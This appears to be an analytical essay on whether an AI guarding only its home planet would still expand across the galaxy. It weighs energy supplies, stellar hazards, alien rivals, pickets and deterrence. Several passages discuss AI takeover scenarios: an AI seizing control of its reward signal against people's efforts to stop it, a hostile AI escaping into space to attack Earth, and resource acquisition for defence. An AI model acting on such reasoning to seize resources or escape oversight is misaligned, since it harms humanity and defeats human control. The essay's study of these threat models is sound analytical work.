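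*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) argues from cases like this that advanced societies and AIs may have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies. Vallstrom counts returns as diminishing if they grow more slowly than any root (square root, cube root and so on) of the resources used. Human life satisfaction meets this definition, since it grows roughly with the logarithm of income. But a logarithm never stops rising, so diminishing returns keep an AI at home only when the gain from expansion is worth less than the resources it takes.

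The supply would also last. Hydrogen makes up about 70% of the Sun's mass, or 1.4 × 10<sup>30</sup> kilograms. At 6.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> joules per kilogram, fusing all of it would release 8.8 × 10<sup>44</sup> joules. Earth's sunlight comes to 5.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules a year, so an AI that extracted the hydrogen and fused it only as needed could light Earth for

8.8 × 10<sup>44</sup> ÷ 5.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> years.

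A rougher calculation gives much the same answer. Left alone, the Sun shines for about ten billion years and burns roughly a tenth of its hydrogen. Burning all of it would give ten times as much light, and sending all that light to Earth would make it last 2.2 billion times as long, or about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> years in total.

These figures assume perfect efficiency. Lifting a kilogram out of the Sun takes about 1.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> joules, or 0.03% of what fusing the hydrogen yields. (Harry gives about a tenth of that, which is inconsistent with the Sun's escape velocity of 618 kilometres a second.) Taking the whole Sun apart would use its entire output for tens of millions of years. The AI would then have to store the hydrogen in bodies with less than about 8% of the Sun's present mass, because heavier ones would start fusing it again. Nobody knows how to build a reactor that runs on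 ordinary hydrogen. Even so, a process that wasted 99% of the energy would still leave enough for more than 10<sup>18</sup> years, about a hundred million times the present age of the universe.

An AI that left the Sun alone would also have plenty of energy. Harry proposes fusion reactors that would float in Jupiter's atmosphere, run on helium and hydrogen, and beam energy to Earth as artificial sunlight. He estimates that the fuel in the giant planets would last 9.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> years. This figure follows from his assumptions and is conservative, because the reaction he chose releases only about a fifth as much energy per kilogram as fusing hydrogen into helium.

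### Natural hazards over billions of years

A planet with enough energy still faces dangers. Over billions of years, the Sun grows brighter and then swells, other stars pass close by, and massive stars explode. An AI could have a reason to act beyond its home system if it couldn't deal with these dangers from inside it.

The Sun is the most predictable of them. *Future trajectories of the Solar System* (Raymond, Kaib and colleagues, 2023) puts Earth's exit from the habitable zone, the range of orbits where a planet can keep liquid water, at about a billion years from now. An AI could shade the planet, or remove gas from the Sun to slow the burning in its core. Harry simulated removing 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> kilograms a year, about a twentieth of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. In his model, Earth stayed in the habitable zone for another 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. The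 Sun's main-sequence life, the period in which it burns hydrogen in its core, grew by only 0.4 billion years. *Lazarus Stars* (2022), which adjusts the rate of removal to keep the star's output steady, gives a gain of 10 billion years, or 6 billion if the AI instead keeps the light reaching Earth steady. The estimates differ widely, but in each case all the work takes place at the Sun.

Later the Sun will become a red giant and may swallow Earth. To be safe, Harry would move the planet to an orbit 1.2 times as wide, using a stream of oxygen from Jupiter that would pass close to Earth and pull it outwards over 100 million years. This would take 3.5 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules, which the Sun gives out in about ten days. Once the Sun had faded to a white dwarf, the reactors on Jupiter would take over.

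These plans are conceptual, and parts of them are alarming. If the shade protecting Earth from the red giant failed, the biosphere would die within hours, so Harry would keep a spare on the Moon. He would also inject 8.2 tonnes of antimatter a year to stop Earth's interior from cooling. But his plans show that the ageing Sun would not force an AI capable of crossing interstellar space to leave, because engineering on that scale is hardly more demanding than sending a working industry to another star.

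Passing stars are a harder case, because the danger comes from outside. About 20 stars come within a parsec (3.3 light years) of the Sun every million years, according to *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate* (2024). Most do little harm at that distance. Raymond and colleagues estimate a 1% chance per billion years that a star will come within 100 times Earth's distance from the Sun. Scaling down the count of 20 by area gives about half a percent, which roughly agrees. A star that close could make Earth collide with Venus, the Moon or the Sun, throw it into interstellar space, or even capture it.

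*The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future* (Kaib, 2025) reports several thousand simulations of the next five billion years. Passing stars made Mercury's orbit 50–80% more likely to become unstable, and for the next 4 to 4.5 billion years they were the most likely cause of any instability among the planets. An AI could correct a disturbed orbit afterwards from inside the system. For Mercury, Harry suggests throwing well under 1% of the planet's mass into space at high speed, so that the recoil nudges the planet back.

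For a very close encounter, it would be better to keep the stars apart, which the AI could do by moving the Sun. In 1987 the physicist Leonid Shkadov proposed hanging an enormous mirror on one side of the Sun, so that more light leaves in one direction and the Sun slowly accelerates in the other, taking its planets along. At full thrust, this would shift the Sun by roughly 1,000 astronomical units in a million years, enough to make a dangerous encounter mostly harmless. A star approaching at 30 kilometres a second covers 100 light years in that time, so the AI would have to track the stars within about that distance, which it could do with telescopes at home. Pushing the other star instead would usually be harder, because most stars are red dwarfs, which give out far less light for their mass than the Sun does.

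While the Sun is still shining, the push uses only light that would be given off anyway. An AI that had taken the Sun apart to save its hydrogen would have to burn some of that hydrogen for each push. Each push would take as much energy as the Sun puts out in a million years, enough to light Earth for about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> years. (With ten times as much warning, it would take a tenth as much energy.) If a star comes within 100 astronomical units once every hundred billion years, as today's rate implies, avoiding stars would use up the hydrogen in about 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> years, whereas lighting Earth alone would take 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> years. Avoiding stars would therefore be the main use of a very long-lived guardian's fuel, but the hydrogen would still last several hundred thousand times the Sun's natural lifetime.

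Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, the brief beams of radiation from some dying or merging stars, would do most of their damage by destroying the ozone layer. Ćirković and Vukotić (2016), in *Long-Term Prospects*, compare three responses: preventing the explosion at its source, sheltering on Earth, and placing a shield between the explosion and Earth. Preventing the explosion would require removing a great deal of matter from a massive star that lives only one to ten million years. Shelters would have to be kilometres deep and could not protect the atmosphere.

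They prefer a shield, a swarm of ice particles in the outer Solar System that electromagnetic fields hold in place between Earth and the explosion. A layer of ice between 13 and 32 centimetres thick, depending on the energy of the gamma rays, lets a tenth of the radiation through. A single body with a radius of 25 to 34 kilometres in the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy objects beyond Neptune, could supply the ice for a swarm twice as wide as Earth. Doubling the thickness of the ice would cut the radiation to a hundredth. The shield would help less against the cosmic rays that follow, reducing them by perhaps a factor of a few.

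The shield has to be in the right place at the right time, but Ćirković and Vukotić acknowledge that no present simulation can date an explosion precisely. A station near the star couldn't warn Earth by reporting the explosion, because its signal would arrive no sooner than the radiation. It might still help by measuring the star closely enough to predict the date. Of all the natural hazards, this gives the AI the best reason to send something out of the system, but it would only need to send a measuring instrument, not build industry there.

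### Local goals with no upper limit

Some home-tied goals can't be satisfied with one star's resources because they have no point at which the AI has done enough. During the 2014 exchange, one participant offered "maximise the concentration of X in this area" as a goal with local scope that could potentially require endless resources. The amount required depends on what "concentration" means. If it means purity, the maximum is 100%, and the AI only has to remove ever fewer stray atoms. If it means density, the AI should keep adding X until it reaches a physical limit. The volume of Earth can hold more than 2,000 times the mass of the Sun before it collapses into a black hole, so an AI that wanted as much matter there as possible would need to dismantle a few thousand nearby stars. Few builders would want this, but they could easily specify such a goal by mistake.

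Protecting Earth for as long as possible is a more natural goal with the same defect. If the AI values every further year equally, each star like the Sun offers up to another 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> years of light, so a delivery time of a few thousand years is no obstacle. The AI would also have a reason to hurry, because the other stars are burning fuel it will want later. Harry suggests collecting some outside material without leaving, by using lasers and magnetic fields around Jupiter to catch interstellar gas as it drifts past. He calculates that this could keep Earth lit for about 1.5 × 10<sup>31</sup> years, but only if 70 billion solar masses of gas eventually pass within reach.

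The case for staying home therefore depends on how long the goal applies and how much weight it gives to the distant future. One star is ample for an AI that must protect Earth for a billion years, or that gives very little weight to the distant future, but not for one that must protect Earth forever and values every year equally. A builder who wrote only "protect Earth" would not have specified which of these goals they meant.

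A goal with a deadline might still give an AI a reason to send probes beyond the home system. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* imagined an AI with orders to keep everyone on Earth as happy as possible "for as long as the sun lasts". It stimulates everyone's brain into permanent bliss, blows up the Sun to complete the task early, and shuts down. Another commenter replied that an AI trying to maximise its chance of success might first send out probes to make sure that the Sun stayed dead and that no aliens revived it. The value of additional checks falls quickly. As Vallstrom points out, *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p* give an overall chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 90%, twenty attempts leave a one in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of failure, and launching another probe would probably put the job at greater risk than that. More probes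 also would not correct an error that all the checks share, such as a wrong idea of what happiness is.

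## The argument that protecting home requires acting far away

One star can supply almost everything that a modest home-tied goal needs, and an AI could deal with most natural hazards from inside its own system. Other agents are harder to deal with. A passing star keeps to its path whatever anyone does, but an attacker can study the defences and wait until it has a better weapon. Most of the case for leaving home therefore concerns rivals, outside agents that could reach the home system and damage what the AI cares about. Written out, it has five premises:

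1. The AI's goal covers a very long future.
2. Rivals may arrive during that time.
3. They could damage what the AI cares about.
4. Forces kept at home might not stop them.
5. Acting early and far away lowers the risk by more than it costs.

The argument usually appears in only a sentence or two. Bostrom describes an AI that cares only about its home planet and would put part of its surplus into "ever-more robust defenses to safeguard the privileged real estate". He expected each new batch of resources to be easier to acquire than the one before, so the AI might keep building indefinitely even if each improvement was worth far less than the last. Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, finds it implausible that a sufficiently advanced AI would remain on Earth. He expects a single AI, or a stable coalition of AIs, to be in charge before much interplanetary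 engineering is possible. Such a ruler could reprogram its servants to want to obey it, so it is unlikely to lose power except to an attack from outside.

In Bostrom's version of the argument, the AI faces no significant rivals, and he assumes that nobody else lives in the region when he says expansion would take few resources. It isn't clear what the AI would need defences against in an empty region, and expanding into an inhabited one may mean a war. The argument still applies if the AI doesn't know whether it is alone, or if rivals may arise later on planets that have no intelligent life yet. An AI that occupied those planets first would prevent the rivals from ever existing, at a time when nobody could resist.

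This argument does not require an ambitious AI. Steven Pinker complains that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence (quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, another instalment of Grace's reading group). But a timid AI could also conclude that protecting home requires acting far away, perhaps sooner than a domineering one would.

### How much of the universe can affect one planet

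Distant events can affect Earth. Nothing travels faster than light, so whatever affects the planet in the next hundred years must start within a hundred light years, a region with more than ten thousand stars. Over a hundred thousand years, the region includes the whole Galaxy. Over a billion years, it includes about eight million galaxies, at the density given by Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. If attackers travel at half the speed of light, the radius halves and the count falls to an eighth. The accelerating expansion of the universe sets a limit, because nothing now more than about 17 billion light years away can ever reach Earth. An attack could in principle come from any of the some 40 billion galaxies within that distance.

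How much this matters depends on how far into the future the AI's goal extends. Suppose attackers able to beat the defences at home turn up once every hundred billion years on average. An AI that guards a fixed list of people for a century has a one in a billion chance of meeting one, and can reasonably ignore it. If it guards Earth for a billion years, the chance is about 1%. If it guards Earth for as long as the Sun's hydrogen could keep the planet lit, an attack is practically certain.

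An AI that gives less weight to later events might never prepare for them. If it discounts the future by 1% a year, a disaster a thousand years away counts for about 1/23,000 as much as the same disaster today. Bostrom argues that discounting doesn't stop an AI from expanding. The resources a probe will gather a hundred million years from now are worth almost nothing today, but the resources needed to launch it then are discounted just as heavily, so the launch is still worthwhile when the time comes. This argument works when the benefit follows soon after the launch. A defensive outpost may stand idle for a million years before anyone attacks, and at 1% a year, such a distant benefit is too small to justify building it. The AI would keep putting the work off until an attacker was a few centuries away, when it might be too late.

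The AI might also aim only to make home safe enough. Tomasik thinks an AI that settles for a good enough plan could kill all humans without spreading to the stars. Bostrom had doubted that settling would help, because an AI looking for any plan with a 95% chance of success might choose one that uses the resources of the cosmos, and would have no reason to look for a simpler one. Tomasik replies that its designers could make it consider simple plans first. For an AI that guards Earth, the level of safety it aims for, and for how long, matters at least as much as how it searches for plans. A 95% chance that Earth survives the next century is probably easy to achieve from home, but a 95% chance that it survives the next 10<sup>20</sup> years may not be.

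### An AI that protects only its own reward

Nobody has closely studied an AI that guards a planet, but several researchers have studied one that wants only to keep its own reward signal high, and it too protects one small thing in one place. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) explains how an AI could end up with this goal by accident. People send the AI a large reward when something in the world satisfies them, and it has to work out what that was. It may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and nothing it observes can refute this. For example, if someone presses a button whenever a robot has cleaned the kitchen, clean kitchens and button presses always occur together. The robot may learn to care about the button, which gives it a reason to take control of the button.

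Such an AI would need hardly any resources to get what it wants. Once the signal is at its maximum, it would use any further resources to keep it there, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking its 32 paperclips. Bostrom calls this pattern infrastructure profusion. *Advanced Artificial Agents* describes a contest in which the AI uses everything it can get to secure its reward against people's growing efforts to stop it. Cohen and colleagues say in The Decoder, in a piece for general readers, that deploying a sufficiently advanced AI of this type would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. A Slashdot repost of a Vice article, *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*, notes that the paper describes nearly all of its assumptions as contestable.

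The AI's rivals in that contest are people, who live on Earth. Once none of them could interfere with its reward, the AI would need another reason to leave. Tomasik thinks simple AIs of this kind would stay at home and press the button, but advanced ones "might need to colonize in order to guard themselves against alien invasion". He adds that they might also want to test their basic beliefs about the world, or to find out whether they could change physics to fit in more button presses before the stars burn out. This last motive assumes that the AI wants to accumulate reward without limit, which is already reason enough for it to want other stars.

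The argument fails if the AI's goal covers only the near future. A reward-protecting AI that cares only about its reward over the next hour, for example, has no reason to secure a perimeter. Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of myopia as one remedy, though they have concerns about it.

In one respect, an AI guarding a planet has a better reason to act far away than one protecting its reward signal. The reward-protecting AI's computer and reward signal might fit inside a spacecraft, so it could try to hide. Earth is thousands of kilometres across, and anyone with a good telescope can predict its position for the next million years, so its guardian can't hide it. Moving it would take a very long time.

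### Whether anyone is coming

Hanson and colleagues built a model to estimate how soon other civilisations might arrive. It covers what they call "grabby" civilisations, which all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, prevent civilisations like ours from arising there, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. The model has only three adjustable numbers: how sharply the chance of a new grabby civilisation rises with time, the timescale of that rise, and the speed of expansion.

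The first number comes from the idea that life has to get through several hard steps, each of which would take far longer on average than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* rises as *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. Their estimate of *n*, based on the history of life on Earth, is about 6, with anything from 3 to 12 plausible. If *n* is 6, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely.

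They assume that humanity has some chance of starting a grabby civilisation soon, so they set the timescale by treating the present as a typical date for one to begin. If grabby civilisations expanded slowly, many of their regions would look much bigger to us than the full moon. Since we see none, they conclude that expansion runs at more than half the speed of light. At such speeds, grabby civilisations would already have occupied most of the places from which anyone could have seen them coming.

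The evidence for the model is that humans seem to have arrived early. Many stars will shine for hundreds or thousands of times as long as the Sun, and hard steps favour planets with plenty of time. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, without grabby civilisations, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, anyone who arises on an untouched planet must do so early, before that happens.

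They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, though the wait could be much shorter. In a scenario with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the wait has a 25% chance of being under 490 million years and a 1% chance of being under 19 million. With twelve hard steps and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, those figures fall to 190 million and 6 million years.

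These waiting times apply if both sides expand and meet partway. If the AI stays home, the other side has to travel the whole distance, which takes at least twice as long in the model. An AI that plans to guard its home for several billion years should still expect visitors. At the paper's average of 10<sup>8</sup> stars per galaxy, even the smallest estimated territory would contain ten trillion stars.

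If the model is right, defending home would require more expansion than most advocates of a defensive perimeter would want. Forces from one star, or even a few thousand, could hardly hold off the forces of ten trillion. To match such a rival, the guardian would have to expand about as fast and as far as the rival did, so it would behave much like an AI that wanted the universe for itself. Otherwise it would have to rely on the newcomers' goodwill. Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about whether civilisations that meet will fight or keep peaceful borders.

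The estimates depend heavily on treating the date humanity appeared as typical, though it is only one data point. They also depend on advanced life being able to arise on planets around small, long-lived stars. Many astronomers think such planets are often unsuitable because their stars flare and they lose their atmospheres early. The authors reply that this explains why humanity appeared so early only if it rules out nearly all of those planets, and that advanced life may arise in ways quite unlike ours.

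*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* disputes the assumption that expanding civilisations must be easy to see. It accepts that the model limits how densely advanced civilisations can be spread through space, but argues that machines could have spread widely without harvesting energy on the scale of a galaxy. Hanson and colleagues had allowed for a similar case. If grabby civilisations change their regions only subtly, we cannot infer how fast they expand from the lack of anything obvious in the sky, and astronomers might one day find faint circular borders among the galaxies.

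A guardian AI would search the sky for rivals with far better telescopes than ours. If it saw nothing, it should lower its estimate of the danger and of the value of acting far away. But seeing nothing would count most against loud, slow rivals, which it would have the most time to prepare for. Fast rivals might already be on their way, with no sign of them having reached Earth yet, and quiet ones might already be close. Earth's four and a half billion years without an invasion are also weak evidence of safety, because if an early invasion had wiped out life on Earth, nobody would have been left to build the AI.

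The same paper's results for the Galaxy are more comforting. Hanson and colleagues estimate that we should expect another civilisation to have ever arisen here only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations becomes grabby. To expect one to be active here now, assuming quiet civilisations last a million years, the figure is one in ten million. Hanson and colleagues find such low chances depressing because they suggest that humanity is unlikely to spread. But if most civilisations end with an AI that stays at home, the chances could be that low, and the Galaxy could contain several such AIs. Each would then have more neighbours to worry about, although those neighbours would mostly stay put.

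### Rivals that start from home

An AI's nearest rival may be another AI from the same planet. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a forum post presented as a quick draft, describes a hypothetical world with several superintelligent AIs. The friendly ones answer to companies, police forces, armies or governments, which might oppose settling space or have no mandate to do it. A hostile AI escapes into space and uses the resources there to grow stronger. It then attacks Earth with a laser beam wider than the planet, or with a redirected rock large enough to cause human extinction.

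This danger doesn't depend on any theory about aliens, and it could arise within decades. Dealing with it also takes far fewer resources if the guardian acts in time. An AI that controls the home system can inspect whatever leaves and stop a rival with a single interceptor. If a rival leaves at half the speed of light and has a ten-year head start, a pursuer at 90% of the speed of light needs another 12.5 years to catch it, more than 11 light years from home. If the rival reaches a star first and builds two ships that each go on to do the same, there are over a thousand ships to catch after ten rounds.

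So the guardian has a strong reason to act early, but it doesn't have to act far away. It would want to control all launches as soon as it could, and it would have to chase anything dangerous that left before then. The AIs in the post that answer to police forces or companies would be badly placed to do this, because their limited mandates might keep them out of the region they needed to watch. The guardian also has a reason to launch few outposts of its own, since they could become rivals if they stopped sharing its goal.

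### Whether forces at home could stop an attack

The post turns its scenario into a general rule, which it calls a minimum viable defence theorem. If gathering resources can give one side a decisive advantage, the defenders must gather at least enough to beat any weapon that someone could build from what they leave unused. In a second version, which covers knowledge, the defenders must invent enough to beat any weapon that someone could build from discoveries they haven't made. This version is a weaker reason to leave home, because an AI can do most of its research there.

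"Theorem" is a generous word for the first version. Anyone who insists on beating the worst possible attacker must have enough to do so, and the hard question is how much is enough. Suppose that the stars within reach contain *R* units of resources, that the guardian uses *D* of them, and that each unit in an attacker's hands takes *k* units to stop. The guardian is safe from an attacker who uses all the rest if

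*D* ≥ *k*(*R* − *D*), or *D* ≥ *kR* / (1 + *k*).

If attack and defence are evenly matched (*k* = 1), the guardian needs half of all resources. If defence is a hundred times as efficient, it needs about 1%, or a billion stars in a galaxy of a hundred billion. A guardian that uses just its own star is safe from the whole Galaxy only if defence is a hundred billion times as efficient as attack.

A commenter on the post thought defence would have a large advantage, at least at first. Tiny pieces of debris can destroy a satellite, and a weapon in space wide enough to focus a laser on the whole Earth would probably be thin and fragile. An AI on Earth could fire a projectile at it and cause a collapse with far fewer resources than the weapon took to build. The commenter expected this advantage to last only until the difference in power began to matter, because a swarm of solar collectors could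 generate orders of magnitude more energy than anything on Earth. The post's author tended to agree, but replied that the argument still applies to an AI that stays further out until it has gathered enough to win.

The physics supports the reply, at least for a planet. A rival at the nearest star could double the energy reaching Earth and overheat the planet with a laser beam carrying less than a billionth of a Sun-like star's output. Mirrors a few kilometres across could keep the beam about as narrow as the planet over that distance, though the rival would need many of them to handle the power. The guardian could probably reflect this beam with a shade in space. But a beam carrying the star's entire output would be about two billion times as intense as sunlight. It would destroy any shade made of known materials, and in about a week it would deliver enough energy to pull Earth apart.

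The guardian could threaten the rival in the same way, but the rival's weapon would be a harder target than a planet. Capturing a star's output takes a swarm of collectors spread over a huge area, perhaps as wide as Earth's orbit, and a beam spread over the whole swarm would be no more than a few times as bright as sunlight on Earth. The rival could lose many collectors and keep firing, while the guardian fails if it loses its one planet. The commenter's point about fragility therefore applies to a single large weapon but much less to a swarm.

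A rival would need a long time to build such a swarm, and the guardian might see it happening and could then attack the early stages with its own lasers, without leaving home. Its warning time would depend on the distance and on the rival's speed. The minimum viable defence rule also overstates what the guardian has to do with other stars. It only has to stop others from turning them into weapons, not do so itself, and a small station at each star that watches for construction and interferes with it might be enough.

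The best support for the claim that forces at home might not be enough is that a rival with one star and enough time could destroy a planet, and no home defence could shield it. This doesn't show that any such rival exists or would want to do so. If the aim is to stop a rival's construction early, a few well-placed stations could also be more useful than a large empire.

### What it would cost to act early

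Bostrom's case for expansion depends on probes that require few resources, and the energy they need is certainly small. Accelerating a one-tonne probe to a tenth of the speed of light takes 4.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> joules, the amount sunlight delivers to Earth in 2.6 seconds or humanity uses in about six and a half hours. An AI that sent a separate probe to each of the Galaxy's hundred billion stars would need the Sun's whole output for two minutes. Braking at the destination and losses on the way would multiply these figures, perhaps by a large factor, but an AI that can collect much of the Sun's light could still supply the energy.

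Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg made the same point on a much larger scale in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). The title refers to how long the Sun takes to emit the energy needed to launch probes towards every galaxy within reach, which is about 8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* cites their work as one reason it is hard to see how expansion could stay local if civilisations capable of it are common and old. The six-hour figure depends on technology that nobody has, including a way to collect nearly all of the Sun's output and very light machines that can replicate themselves after travelling between galaxies.

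An AI guarding its home would care mainly about whether an expedition could make home less safe, since the energy used would be negligible to it. A probe might alert a rival that would otherwise have ignored Earth, or the rival might see the probe as an attack. An outpost might turn against the AI that built it. These risks don't shrink as technology reduces the resources each probe requires, so Bostrom's claim that building could go on indefinitely doesn't follow from that reduction alone.

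The answer depends heavily on how the danger is distributed. Suppose that Earth faces a 1% risk, that each new outpost halves whatever risk remains, and that each also adds a one in a billion risk of its own. The AI would then stop at 23 outposts. If each outpost adds a one in a million risk instead, it would stop at 13. Both are tiny numbers of outposts for a galaxy. But suppose that the 1% is spread evenly over a hundred billion stars, and that an outpost removes only the danger from the star it watches. Each outpost then removes a risk of one in 10<sup>13</sup>. The AI would build none if each added a one in a billion risk, but if it could get the added risk below one in 10<sup>13</sup>, it would build one at every star.

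We don't know which of these cases is closer to the truth, so we can't say with much confidence that acting far away would be worthwhile. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges the more general claim that power is useful to agents with almost any goal. The defence argument could hold even if he is right, because it concerns one sort of goal and one use of power. But its proponents still have to show that control over distant places makes home safer on balance, and a short remark that more resources allow better defences doesn't show this.

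### Two AIs with different homes

Suppose the rival is also home-tied and wants to protect a planet a thousand light years away. What it wants for that planet doesn't conflict with what Earth's guardian wants for Earth. Neither gains from harm to the other's planet as such, and each has its own star for energy. They would compete for resources only if one of them had a goal without limits, and even then only after a very long time.

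The two AIs could still fight out of fear. Each is indifferent to the other's planet, so it would destroy that planet if this made its own home even slightly safer. Let *a* be the chance that the other AI will attack if left alone, and *f* the chance that a first strike fails and provokes a counterattack that destroys the attacker's home. An AI that cares only about its own planet should strike first if *f* is smaller than *a*. But the other AI can make the same comparison. If each expects the other to find *f* small, each has reason to raise its estimate of *a*, and they could go to war with no other reason to fight.

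The ability to hit back after losing keeps *f* large. A guardian whose weapons were all near Earth might lose them together with the planet, so an attacker could hope to get away with a first strike. If the guardian hid some weapons far from home, with orders to retaliate, the attacker would almost certainly lose its own planet too. This gives a home-tied AI a reason to act beyond its system, though it wouldn't need to occupy anything, and a handful of hidden weapons might be enough.

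Deterrence should work unusually well between two AIs of this kind, because each has one irreplaceable thing and the other knows where it is. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has no such weak point once it has spread over many stars, because losing any one of them would barely reduce how many paperclips it could make.

The two AIs could also make a deal, since each would give up almost nothing by sparing the other's planet. Bostrom points out that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others check that it has done so, to make agreements possible. Checking would be hard at this distance, because asking a question and getting an answer would take two thousand years, and each AI would need trustworthy inspectors inside the other's system. Neither could easily rule out that the other was pretending to care only about its own planet.

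Two AIs tied to the same place have much more to fight about. An AI that wants to protect Earth and one that wants to torment its people can't both get what they want, and AIs that serve hostile countries might not be able to either. They would probably settle the conflict on Earth. But if the loser had sent something into space first, the winner would have a distant rival that knew exactly where Earth was.

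## How far out a defence would have to reach

An AI protecting its planet from rivals has four broad options. It can fortify the home system and leave everything else alone. It can post pickets, small distant stations that watch and report without using the resources around them. It can arm those pickets. Or it can occupy the surrounding systems so that nobody else can use them. These options differ in what they stop and in how fast the resources they require grow with *R*, the distance from home that the AI tries to cover.

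| Defence | What it adds | What gets past it | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortified home | Shields, lasers and interceptors in one place | Beams too strong to shield against; projectiles that arrive with too little warning | Doesn't depend on *R* |
| Watching pickets | Earlier notice of anything slower than light, and clues to who sent it | Beams, which arrive as soon as the alarm does | With the surface, *R*² |
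| Armed pickets | A way to wreck a weapon while a rival is still building it | A rival already too strong for one station | With the number of stars, roughly *R*³ |
| Occupied systems | Stars that no rival can use, and their resources | Stronger rivals from further out | Up to *R*³, but so does the income |

### How much warning a picket gives

Suppose a picket at distance *R* sees an attacker pass on its way to Earth at a fraction *b* of the speed of light, *c*. The picket's message takes *R*/*c* to reach home, and the attacker takes *R*/(*bc*). Home therefore gets

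warning = (*R*/*c*)(1/*b* − 1).

Pickets give ample warning of a slow attacker but very little of a fast one, because a fast attacker follows close behind their message. The table shows how far out the pickets must be to give ten years' warning.

| Attacker's speed (fraction of *c*) | Distance for ten years' notice | Stars inside that distance | Pickets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1 light year | only the Sun | about 5 |
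| 0.5 | 10 light years | about a dozen | 400 |
| 0.9 | 90 light years | about 12,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.99 | 990 light years | over 10 million | 4 million |

There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light year near the Sun. At that density, a sphere 990 light years in radius would hold 16 million stars, but the Galaxy's disc thins out above and below us, so the real number is probably nearer 11 million. The last column assumes that each picket detects anything that passes within one light year. Each picket then covers a disc of radius *r* = 1 light year on a sphere of radius *R*, so the AI needs about 4(*R*/*r*)² pickets, plus some extra because discs don't fit together without gaps.

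Launching four million one-tonne pickets at a tenth of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a hundredth of a second. Time is a bigger problem than energy. The outermost pickets would need ten thousand years to reach their posts, and they wouldn't stay in formation, because stars and pickets closer to the centre of the Galaxy orbit it in less time. In roughly thirty million years, the drift would be as large as the shell. The AI would have to keep steering its pickets back or replacing them.

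The attacker also chooses the speed. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 of the speed of light takes about five times as much energy per kilogram, but the defender must then move the pickets eleven times as far out and build over a hundred times as many. Going to 0.999 takes three or four times as much energy again and pushes the pickets out to 10,000 light years. Gas and dust between the stars would wear away such a fast projectile and might make it glow, which limits how fast it can usefully go, but nobody knows what the limit is.

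Ten years of warning would be useful. A projectile of about 550 tonnes at 0.99 of the speed of light carries as much energy as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Stopping it would be hard, but making it miss is much easier. When an alarm sent from 990 light years away reaches Earth, the projectile is still 9.9 light years away. A laser beam fired at once meets it five years later, with five years left before it arrives. A sideways push of 4 centimetres a second is then enough to make it miss Earth. If the projectile can steer, it will correct its course, so the outcome depends on whether it runs out of steering fuel before the defender stops firing its lasers.

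A picket adds no warning if home could see the launch, because light from the launch reaches home at the same moment as any message the picket sends about it. For a launch at distance *D*, home gets (*D*/*c*)(1/*b* − 1) of notice. A picket closer than *D* that detected the attacker only as it passed would give less. A launch would be hard to miss if the rival pushed its projectile with a laser, since the laser would have to point towards Earth and any light that spilled past the projectile would continue in our direction.

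Pickets therefore help with detection only when an object is too faint to see from home, and a larger telescope at home could also solve that problem. An object's brightness falls with the square of its distance, while the light a telescope collects rises with the square of its width. To see from 990 light years what a picket sees from one, the AI needs a telescope 990 times as wide as the picket's. That may be much easier than running four million stations. Pickets would still have the advantage of seeing a projectile from the side, which lets them trace its path back to whoever sent it. A guardian that relies on retaliation needs that information.

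Invaders who mean to stop at Earth are much easier to see coming. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes a 2025 essay by the researcher Beren Millidge on this. An invasion ship can't count on friendly equipment at its destination, so it must carry fuel for braking, plus more fuel to accelerate that fuel. If getting one tonne up to speed takes ten tonnes at launch, also stopping it takes a hundred. The ship has to point its exhaust at the defenders while it slows. Even a ship that brakes by dragging a magnetic field through thin gas would heat the gas and glow. Millidge expects a large fleet to brake for thousands of years. If a fleet slowed steadily from half the speed of light over a thousand years, Earth could see it 750 years before it arrived, even without pickets.

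### Stopping a weapon before it is finished

For a beam of light, *b* is 1, so the warning is zero at any distance. The guardian's only notice comes from seeing the rival build its swarm of collectors. If the work takes *T* years, the guardian, watching from home, sees it begin *T* years before the beam arrives. The distance doesn't matter, because light from the construction travels as fast as the beam.

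Distance matters for the reply. News of the construction takes *R*/*c* to reach home, and a laser beam from home takes another *R*/*c* to go back. The guardian can interrupt the work only if

2*R*/*c* < *T*.

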